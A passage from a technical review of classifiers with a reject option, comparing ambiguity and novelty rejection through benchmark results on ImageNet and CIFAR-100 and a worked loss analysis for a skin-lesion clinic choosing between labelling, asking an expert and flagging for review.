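The same year, Narasimhan and colleagues tested their black-box rule on ImageNet without any novel training images. Half of the test images were novel. At each rejection rate, they counted 0.25 for every accepted familiar image with a wrong label and 0.75 for every accepted novel image, then divided the total by the number of accepted images. The results below are areas under the curve of this loss against rejection rate. Rejecting images at random would give about 0.40 if the classifier mislabelled a fifth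 of the familiar ones.

The experiments tested two novelty scores. The L1 score is the feature sum described earlier. The residual score measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which familiar images vary most.

| Novel images | Softmax confidence | SIRC, L1 | Black-box, L1 | SIRC, residual | Black-box, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
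| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.283 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist-O | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Texture | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

With the residual score, the black-box rule had the best result on five of the eight collections but did worse than softmax confidence on Texture, OpenImages-O and ImageNet-O. With the L1 score, it did worse than softmax confidence on all eight.

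Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results on the last three collections to the novelty scores, which detect those images poorly. Poor detection cannot fully explain the failure with L1, because SIRC used the same score and was never more than 0.007 worse than softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, the black-box rule with L1 even beat SIRC with L1 in all 17 tests. The size of the feature sum depends on the network, and the black-box rule, unlike SIRC, is sensitive to that size. A scale mismatch is therefore a likely cause, although the experiments did not isolate it.

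Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They measured the percentage of accepted images that were either mislabelled or novel, averaged over coverage. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the black-box rule with L1 scored 20.26% on near novelty and 36.81% on far novelty, the same as softmax confidence. One would expect this match if the feature sum were so large that its inverse hardly affected the combined score.

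### Density ratios learned from novel images

A designer who has unlabelled images from deployment can use them to learn the density ratio instead of using an existing score. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this loss-based approach on CIFAR-100. When the novel training images came from a general collection and the novel test images from five others, a black-box rule was best in seven of ten tests and the loss-based estimator in three. When the novel training and test images came from the same collection, the loss-based estimator was best in five of seven tests.

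The amount of novel data does not explain this improvement, because the training mixture was 90% novel when the collections differed and 10% novel when they matched. The loss-based estimator's score on Texture improved from 0.292 to 0.218 when the novel training images came from Texture itself instead of OpenImages, a general collection of photographs, even though there were far fewer of them.

The individual numbers are noisy. Softmax confidence does not use the mixture, yet its result on resized LSUN images was 0.392 in one set of runs and 0.291 in another. This difference, which may be due to retraining the network, is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

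In 2024, Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on ImageNet. They learned the density ratio from a mixture in which half the images were novel. They took these novel images from up to half of each novel collection and used the rest for testing. Their measure, given in the table in per cent, is the mean of selective risk and the novel acceptance rate, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Novel images | Softmax confidence | Best pair with a ready-made score | SIRC with POSCOD's ratio | Linear rule with POSCOD's ratio |
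|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 16.99 | 14.27 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 12.96 | 12.67 | 7.44 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 6.76 | 8.02 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 6.95 | 10.50 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 8.66 | 9.75 | 6.48 |

The linear rule, $\hat r+\mu\hat g$, did best on every collection. Both parts were necessary, since the learned ratio alone did worse than softmax confidence on four of the five. Even a perfect novelty detector would score about 10 on this measure if the classifier mislabelled a fifth of the familiar images, because it would not reject those errors.

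However, POSCOD trained on images from the novel collections used in the test, an advantage the ready-made scores lacked. On SSB-hard, POSCOD improved on softmax confidence by 11.10 points, compared with 0.48 for the best pair with a ready-made score. Much of this difference may come from the extra data rather than the form of the rule.

### How much the linear form matters

When the novelty score was ready-made, SIRC had the best result on SSB-hard (16.99, against 17.40 for the best linear pair) and on NINCO (12.96, against 13.37). The linear rule did best on the three far collections.

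These exceptions are consistent with the theory, because the weighted sum is optimal only when it combines the true conditional risk and the true density ratio. With other novelty scores, the best boundary can be curved, and SIRC's curve may lie closer to it than any straight line.

The comparison between 14.27 and 6.37 on SSB-hard seems fairer, since both rules used the same two inputs. But SIRC's usual settings may work poorly with a density ratio if the ratio is close to zero for most familiar images and very large for a few.

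Franc and colleagues checked how much these settings matter by comparing the usual ones with parameters tuned on the test images. This tuning is impossible in practice, but it shows the best that each form of rule can achieve. For this experiment, they learned the ratio from samples that contained only novel images.

| Novel images | SIRC, usual settings | Linear, weight from the formula | SIRC, tuned | Linear, tuned |
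|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 13.24 | 6.10 | 6.59 | 5.88 |
| NINCO | 10.94 | 8.05 | 6.61 | 6.67 |
| iNaturalist | 6.39 | 4.35 | 4.78 | 4.04 |
| Textures | 10.49 | 4.48 | 7.45 | 4.23 |
| OpenImage-O | 8.59 | 7.37 | 6.21 | 5.82 |

On SSB-hard, tuning reduced the gap between SIRC and the linear rule from 7.14 points to 0.71. On NINCO, tuned SIRC was slightly better than the tuned linear rule. A large gap remained only on Textures. In these tests, the linear rule's main practical advantage is therefore that a good weight can be derived from the theory without tuning.

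Tuned SIRC could perform best on NINCO because even a ratio learned from clean novel images is an estimate. On four of the five collections, the linear rule did better with POSCOD's ratio, which was learned from a mixture, than with the ratio learned from clean samples and the weight set by the formula.

When Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from the mixture with an ordinary sigmoid instead of the corrected one, the linear rule's score on SSB-hard worsened from 6.37 to 7.28, while SIRC's improved from 14.27 to 11.27. SIRC then beat the linear rule on iNaturalist, 4.34 to 5.15. Used alone, the ordinary sigmoid's ratio did slightly better than the corrected one on all five collections, so the correction seems to help the linear rule by putting the ratio on the right scale rather than by ranking images better. Franc and colleagues report that POSCOD's advantage holds across a wide range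 of $\alpha$ and of the share of novel images in the mixture.

### One score or two with newer networks

Results for newer networks are less uniform. In 2025, Heng and Soh tested two large models on ImageNet mixed with four collections of novel-class images. The models were a version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, and EVA, which had conventional supervised training. Heng and Soh measured the percentage of accepted images that were misclassified or novel, averaged over acceptance rates.

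| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 11.6 | 8.20 |
| SIRC | 28.4 | 8.96 |
| Gap between the two largest raw outputs | 9.73 | 6.80 |
| Distance to correctly against wrongly labelled training images | 9.09 | 5.70 |
| Weighted sum of output gap and distance score | 8.31 | 5.75 |

Adding the two scores helped with CLIP but not with EVA, where the distance score alone was marginally better. The distance score uses nearest neighbours for CLIP and the centres of feature clusters for EVA. Heng and Soh chose weights of 10 for CLIP and 1,000 for EVA to balance the sizes of the two scores. These weights depend on the units of the scores and do not represent the loss from accepting a novel image.

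The distance score did well even though it was computed without novel images and so did not meet the condition for its proof of optimality. The novel images in these collections may lie closer to the classifier's past mistakes than to its successes. The distance score is less reliable with some networks. Heng and Soh tested an older ResNet-50 on altered images of familiar classes. The two distance scores alone gave 21.1 and 25.3, compared with 16.5 for softmax confidence. Adding the output gap to the better distance score reduced its figure to 15.8.

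Li and colleagues instead used a rule that accepts an image only if it passes one threshold on softmax confidence and another on a novelty score. This gives the rectangular region described earlier, whereas the optimal rule gives a triangular one. The results below use the same measure on which the black-box rule with L1 scored 20.26%. The "best single score" in these results may itself be a combination, such as SIRC.

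| Familiar images and network | Novelty | Softmax confidence | Best single score | Best pair of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | 20.26% | 19.85% | 19.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 36.81% | 33.60% | 31.31% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | near | 24.14% | 24.14% | 22.62% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | far | 9.82% | 9.30% | 7.73% |

A pair of thresholds cannot do worse than a single-score rule in this comparison, because setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves a single-score rule. Only the size of the gain is therefore informative. That estimate is optimistic because Li and colleagues use the test images to pick the best thresholds at each level of coverage.

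They conclude that a second score helps with far novelty but adds little for near novelty. Their results for DINOv3, a larger pre-trained network, only partly support this. Pairing softmax confidence with ReAct, a novelty score that limits unusually large internal features, reduced DINOv3's figure for near novelty on ImageNet from 16.8% to 14.6%.

Better training can help as much as adding a second score. SURE+, a training method from Li and colleagues, uses heavily altered images and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the figure for softmax confidence alone to 17.3% for near novelty and 31.4% for far novelty. The reduction for near novelty was larger than any second score achieved with the original network. Adding the best second score for each kind of novelty to SURE+ lowered the figures further, to 16.9% and 25.3%.

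Li and colleagues also report an F1 score, for which higher is better:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{accepted images with a correct label}}{\text{accepted images}+\text{familiar images}}.$$

Accepting one more image raises $F_1$ if the probability that its label is correct exceeds half the current $F_1$. The best rule therefore compares that probability with a threshold, and if the probability were known exactly, no pair of scores could do better. The same is true of Heng and Soh's measure, which also counts every wrong acceptance equally. When a pair of scores does better on these measures, it does so because each score compensates for the other's estimation errors. The results do not test the theoretical case for two scores, which depends on users having different costs.

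One of the checks by Li and colleagues appears to contain an error. They paired softmax confidence with ViM, a novelty score that combines the residual with the network's raw outputs. The result for near novelty on CIFAR-100 was 19.8% with ViM in the novelty role and 67.3% with the roles exchanged. Exchanging the roles should change nothing, because an image must pass both thresholds either way. The cause may be the range of thresholds they searched, so the check is weak evidence for their conclusion that ViM is unsuitable for finding misclassifications.

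### What the benchmarks leave untested

A designer has to choose thresholds before knowing what novel inputs will arrive in deployment. Li and colleagues tested this situation once, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs, then applied those thresholds when the novel inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST. The table gives the F1 scores.

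| Rule | Thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores was still best, by 1.1 points. But the unsuitable thresholds made that rule 5.9 points worse, over five times the gain from the second score. Results from one pair of novel collections are not enough to estimate how large this loss usually is.

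POSCOD's training and test images came from the same novel collections, so its results also don't show how well it handles other kinds of novelty. The CIFAR-100 results of Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that a learned ratio can lose much of its advantage when the kind of novelty changes.

Image collections also differ in ways unrelated to their classes, such as resolution and cropping. A network that learns to separate two collections may rely on these differences, which would not help a clinic whose familiar and novel photographs come from the same camera. In one set of runs by Narasimhan and colleagues, the black-box rule with L1 scored 0.226 on the original version of LSUN and 0.294 on the resized one, so how researchers prepare images can matter as much as which method they choose.

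Some images in a novel collection may also belong to familiar classes. Li and colleagues removed 2,502 overlapping images from the near collections for CIFAR-100 and 1,305 from the far ones. If such images remain, labelling them correctly lowers a classifier's score.

Novel inputs are often far rarer in practice than in these tests. Half of the test images in Narasimhan and colleagues' main experiments were novel, and their training mixtures contained at least 10% novel images. In the measures used by Li and colleagues, the share of novel images depends on the size of each collection, and SSB-hard is more than eight times the size of NINCO. The best rule may change with the share of novel inputs.

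Most of the reported figures average over every level of coverage or rejection, so two methods with the same average can perform differently at the level a user needs. For example, a method that does well only when it accepts 30% of familiar cases is of no use to a hospital that must accept at least 80%.

All of these benchmarks score a rejected image the same way, whether the model rejected it as ambiguous or as novel. The researchers did not send rejected images to a specialist, request a second photograph or measure the time either would take. Their results therefore cannot show whether knowing why the model rejected an image is useful.

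## Whether ambiguity and novelty call for different responses

The benchmarks don't count rejected images, but a clinic has to do something with each one. For a dark lesion, it can ask a dermatologist to choose between mole and melanoma. The same approach can do harm with a pink nodule, because its true diagnosis may not be on the model's list.

### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Engineers who monitor machines faced this difference decades ago. A monitoring system learns a machine's operating modes from past recordings, but a new mode can appear that nobody has recorded. Dubuisson and Masson (1993), in *A statistical decision rule with incomplete knowledge about classes*, therefore distinguished ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fit several known classes, from distance rejection, for inputs far from all of them. In current notation, the two tests are

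$$r(x)>t_a\quad\text{(ambiguity)},\qquad p_I(x)<t_d\quad\text{(distance)},$$

where $t_a$ and $t_d$ are thresholds. The distance test uses only the density of familiar inputs, so it is the best test for novelty only under an assumption such as evenly spread novel inputs. Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, points out that the two tests need not use the same measure of confidence.

Hendrickx and colleagues classify models by the type of rejection they support. A model of the density of the training inputs supports only novelty rejection. A model that learns only how labels depend on inputs, such as logistic regression or a decision tree, supports only ambiguity rejection. A joint model of inputs and labels supports both, but it is hard to fit when the inputs have many features.

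Some designers obtain both kinds of rejection from one classifier by making a further assumption. For example, with a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary, the designer can treat inputs close to the boundary as ambiguous and assume that inputs unusually far from it are novel. This assumption fails for a Merkel cell carcinoma that looks like a typical basal cell carcinoma, because it lies at an ordinary distance from the boundary.

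If nobody needs to know why the model rejected an input, the survey recommends rejecting any input that fails either test. If the reason matters, the designer also needs a way to handle inputs that fail both tests. Designers usually do this by running the tests in a carefully chosen order.

### Studies with two kinds of rejection

Hendrickx and colleagues found few applied studies of rejection. The medical diagnosis systems in their survey all use only ambiguity rejection. Systems that use both ambiguity and novelty rejection sort banknotes, detect faults in steam generators, decide on loans, score sleep stages and read handwritten digits. They describe how these systems reject inputs, but not what people did with the rejected cases.

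An early comparison suggests that the two kinds of rejection can have opposite effects. *Effect of reject option on classifier performance* (Dreiseitl and Osl, 2011) applied each to logistic regression models, using an artificial dataset and data from patients with suspected heart attacks. Ambiguity rejection removed cases with a predicted probability near 0.5, and distance rejection removed outliers found by a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data. Ambiguity rejection increased the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model separates the two classes, while distance rejection reduced it. Neither had a noticeable effect on calibration.

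A likely reason is that logistic regression gives extreme probabilities to inputs far from its boundary. If most of those predictions are correct, removing outliers removes easy cases. The density-ratio test raised selective risk in the skin-lesion model for the same reason. The heart-attack data also could not show the main benefit of distance rejection, because every patient either had a heart attack or did not, so every outlier belonged to one of the two classes.

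Other designs build both kinds of rejection into the classifier. In *Combination of One-Class Support Vector Machines for Classification with Reject Option*, Hanczar and Sebag (2014) draw a separate boundary around each of two classes. They treat an input inside both boundaries as ambiguous and an input outside both as an outlier. In *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers*, Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues use one stage to separate the known classes and another to enclose the known data as protection against changing conditions.

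*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, to reject inputs in two ways. For each possible label, conformal prediction calculates a p-value, the fraction of examples that are at least as strange as the new input would be with that label. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level $\varepsilon$. With two classes, a set with one label is a prediction. The paper interprets a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection.

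The method also gives an error rate for the inputs it labels. If new inputs follow the same distribution as the examples, the set omits the true label with probability $\varepsilon$. An empty set always omits it and a set with both labels never does, so

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{one label})=\frac{\varepsilon-P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

For example, if $\varepsilon=0.10$, 4% of sets are empty, and 80% contain one label, then 7.5% of the single-label predictions are wrong. The guarantee does not cover novel inputs because they come from a different distribution.

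The two outputs may also fail to match the two causes. Suppose strangeness is one minus the estimated probability of the label, and 2% of examples have a strangeness of at least 0.5. If the classifier gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, both labels have a p-value of about 0.02. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the set is empty, so the input counts as novel even though it is as ambiguous as possible. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the set contains both labels, so the same input counts as ambiguous. A novel input can also get an ordinary prediction if the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.96 and, say, a fifth of the examples have a strangeness of 0.04 or more.

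### Choosing between three actions

Whether ambiguity and novelty call for different responses depends on the loss from each response. The following derivation extends the loss framework to two ways of abstaining. It does not come from a published study, and the loss values are invented.

| Action | Loss if familiar | Loss if novel |
|---|---|---|
| Label the input | $r$ on average | 1 |
| Ask an expert to choose among the known labels | 0.1 | 0.6 |
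| Flag the input for novelty review | 0.3 | 0 |

An expert limited to the known labels will sometimes notice that none of them fits, so asking the expert about a novel input incurs a smaller loss than labelling it. Flagging a familiar input as novel incurs a larger loss than asking, because the flag might lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

As before, let $\eta$ be the probability that the input is novel. The expected losses are

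$$L_{\text{label}}=(1-\eta)\,r+\eta,\qquad L_{\text{ask}}=0.1\,(1-\eta)+0.6\,\eta,\qquad L_{\text{flag}}=0.3\,(1-\eta).$$

Two inputs show how the best response can differ.

| $r$ | $\eta$ | Label | Ask | Flag | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.412 | 0.110 | 0.294 | ask |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.608 | 0.400 | 0.120 | flag |

A model with only one rejection output would have to handle both inputs the same way. The total loss would be 0.510 if it asked about both and 0.414 if it flagged both, compared with 0.230 if it took the best action for each.

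The difference between the two ways of abstaining is

$$L_{\text{ask}}-L_{\text{flag}}=0.8\,(\eta-0.25).$$

Asking is therefore better when $\eta$ is below 0.25 and flagging is better when it is above. The conditional risk $r$ has disappeared because neither response uses the classifier's label. For general losses, let $a_I$ and $a_O$ be the losses from asking about familiar and novel inputs, and $f_I$ and $f_O$ those from flagging them. If asking is cheaper for familiar inputs and flagging is cheaper for novel ones, asking is better when

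$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}<\frac{f_I-a_I}{a_O-f_O}.$$

The left-hand side is the odds of novelty, $o(x)=\pi g(x)/(1-\pi)$. Here the right-hand side is $0.2/0.6=1/3$, so at a novelty share of 10% the clinic should flag a rejected input if its density ratio $g(x)$ is above 3.

The conditional risk still affects whether to label the input at all. Comparing labelling with each alternative gives two conditions, both of the same form as the rule with one rejection action:

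$$r+0.4\,o\le0.1\quad\text{(no worse than asking)},\qquad r+o\le0.3\quad\text{(no worse than flagging)}.$$

With these losses, every input that meets the first condition also meets the second. If the loss for asking about a familiar input were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limit in the first condition would rise to 0.2 and both conditions would matter. For example, an input with $r=0$ and $o=0.4$ would meet the first but not the second. The region where the model should label inputs would have two sloping edges, so no single weight on $g$ would describe it.

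The best response also does not always match the main reason for rejection. For an input with $r=0.5$ and $\eta=0.3$, ambiguity contributes 0.35 to the expected loss from labelling and novelty contributes 0.30, but flagging has a lower expected loss (0.21) than asking (0.25). For an input with $r=0$ and $\eta=0.22$, novelty is the only risk, but asking has a lower expected loss (0.210) than labelling (0.220) or flagging (0.234). A system that reports "ambiguous" or "novel" according to the larger risk would therefore misroute some inputs.

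This result assumes that the expert finds all familiar cases equally easy. If asking about a very ambiguous familiar input cost 0.25 instead of 0.1, the boundary for that input would fall from $\eta=0.25$ to about 0.08. The choice between asking and flagging would then depend on ambiguity as well as the odds of novelty.

### What the second response is worth

In the skin-lesion model, the losses for 1,000 photographs at a novelty share of 10% are as follows.

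| Kind of photograph | Label | Ask | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mole | 19.6 | 67.2 | 189.0 |
| Dark, uneven lesion | 57.0 | 15.3 | 40.5 |
| Pink nodule | 95.4 | 67.5 | 40.5 |

The clinic should label clear moles, ask about dark lesions and flag pink nodules, for a total loss of 75.4. The lowest possible loss would be 102.4 if asking were the only way to abstain and 100.6 if flagging were. Having both options therefore reduces the loss by about a quarter.

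This saving depends on how common novel inputs are. The model should label pink nodules if the novelty share is below 2.4%, ask about them if it is between 2.4% and 5.3%, and flag them if it is higher. Below 5.3%, the clinic would flag nothing, so the second response would save nothing.

The second response is also useless if one of the two has no greater loss than the other on both familiar and novel inputs. For example, if novelty review meant an appointment with the same dermatologist after some extra paperwork, asking the dermatologist directly would never have a higher expected loss, whatever the probability of novelty.

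Improving a single response can reduce the loss more than adding a second one. If the dermatologist is allowed to give any diagnosis, including ones the model has never seen, asking might incur a loss of 0.1 for familiar and novel lesions alike. Flagging would then be better only for inputs more than two-thirds likely to be novel. Pink nodules are 40% likely to be novel, so the clinic would ask about them too, and its loss would fall to 55.9, a larger reduction than adding a separate novelty review would bring.

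### Rejections that are themselves mistakes

Flagging an input as novel can be a mistake too. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2025), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, study systems such as those that match a photograph of a face against a gallery of known people. The system names the most similar person if the similarity is high enough, and otherwise declares the person unknown. A separate score ranks these decisions by how far to trust them, without changing them, so that an operator can check the doubtful ones or take another photograph.

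The risk depends on which decision the system made. In current notation, naming a person is wrong with probability $\eta+(1-\eta)r$, and declaring the person unknown is wrong with probability $1-\eta$. A high probability of novelty therefore makes a name less trustworthy and a declaration of "unknown" more trustworthy. The better decision also depends on the losses. For a pink nodule, labelling is wrong 42% of the time and declaring it novel is wrong 60% of the time, so labelling would be better if all errors were equally bad. With the losses above, flagging it is better because an unnecessary review is much less harmful than a missed novel cancer.

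Erlygin and colleagues give separate weights to accepting an unknown person, naming the wrong person and rejecting a known one, and they choose the weights on validation data. On the IJB-C face image collection, they set the similarity threshold so that the system accepted 10% of unknown people. They then measured how much performance improved as they removed the least trusted decisions, on a scale where 0 is random removal and 1 is perfect. Tuning the weights raised the score from 0.44, with equal weights, to 0.83. With equal weights, many small rejection risks dominated the ranking of decisions.

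The method of Erlygin and colleagues also addresses a mistake that $1-\eta$ does not detect. A blurred photograph of a known person may resemble nobody in the gallery, so the model assigns a probability close to one that the person is unknown, and the rejection looks safe. The method adds a penalty when this probability is high but the image is too poor to suggest any particular identity. The natural response is to take another photograph.

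The evidence is weaker for this penalty than for tuned weights. When the system accepted 5% of unknown people on IJB-C, the tuned score was 0.76 with or without the penalty. The paper reports a gain of 0.16 from adding the penalty in its significance test, but the baseline of 0.60 is the score for the version with equal weights. On VoxBlink, a collection of voice recordings, the penalty raised the tuned score by 0.04 and 0.07 at two settings and made no difference at a third.

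Tuning a single score can also improve detection of one kind of error at the expense of another. On Yahoo Answers, a benchmark for sorting questions by topic, nearly all the errors were rejections of known topics. The tuned score detected these well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, but its area for detecting wrongly accepted questions was only 0.20, far worse than chance. Erlygin and colleagues attribute such trade-offs to compressing several costs into one number. If different people check acceptances and rejections, giving each group its own ranking may therefore work better. The experiments did not test this, because they removed doubtful acceptances and rejections in the same way.

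### The case for one rejection output

A single reject output is simpler to build and use. In PRTools' *rejectc*, a function for adding a reject option to a classifier, the designer chooses either ambiguity or outlier rejection, and the classifier gains one extra output. Staff need only one set of instructions. With two reject outputs, someone has to decide what happens when an input seems both ambiguous and novel.

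The three-action rule resolves that overlap and adds little complexity. With the losses above, the model flags an input if $\eta$ is above 0.25. Otherwise, it labels the input if $r+0.4\,o\le0.1$ and asks an expert if not. Running two queues is the greater burden. A second queue prevents losses equivalent to about 25 misdiagnoses per 1,000 photographs, so it is worthwhile if it costs the clinic less than that to run.

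Poor estimates of novelty are a more serious objection, since familiar data alone cannot determine $\eta$. If the estimates led the clinic to flag dark lesions and ask about pink nodules, its loss would be 127.6, worse than with either response alone. However, the estimates do not have to be very accurate to be useful. If the clinic sent each rejected photograph to the right place with the same probability $q$, and still labelled all the clear moles, its expected loss would be

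$$127.6-52.2\,q.$$

When $q$ is above about 52%, this is lower than the loss from flagging every rejected input. Mistakes near the boundary also add little to the expected loss. For an input with $\eta=0.30$, asking instead of flagging adds only 0.04.

Real errors are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, because a novelty detector may misjudge an entire group of inputs. If it gave every pink nodule a novelty probability of zero, the model would label them all and the loss would rise to 130.3. Having only one way to abstain would not help, because the decision to abstain would still depend on the novelty estimate. The loss would still be 130.3 if the clinic could only ask, and 155.5 if it could only flag.

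The case for a single output is strongest when a system has only one possible fallback. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2018) gives the example of a driver-assistance system that switches off and returns control to the driver when it is too uncertain. The driver has to take over whether the camera image is ambiguous or shows something new. For health care, by contrast, the paper mentions both further tests and expert opinions as possible responses.

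Even when all rejected inputs go to the same fallback, noting why each was rejected can help with later improvements. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest asking an expert to label rejected inputs, since novelty rejections could reveal new types of data and ambiguity rejections could refine the boundary between known classes. Van der Plas, Meert and Davis, in *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, describe a system that rejects sleep recordings that differ substantially from the training data. These rejections can help identify groups of patients missing from that data. A hospital could then recruit such patients for the next training set, while the same technician continued to score all the rejected recordings.

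When a classifier records an input as novel, someone still has to find out why, because a new disease, a broken sensor and a rare form of a known disease can all produce unusual inputs. Class-incremental learning, which adds new classes to a model after deployment, has to distinguish inputs from a new class from mere outliers, which rejection methods usually don't do. If most of a clinic's flagged photographs come from one camera, the clinic should check that camera before adding a new diagnosis to the model.
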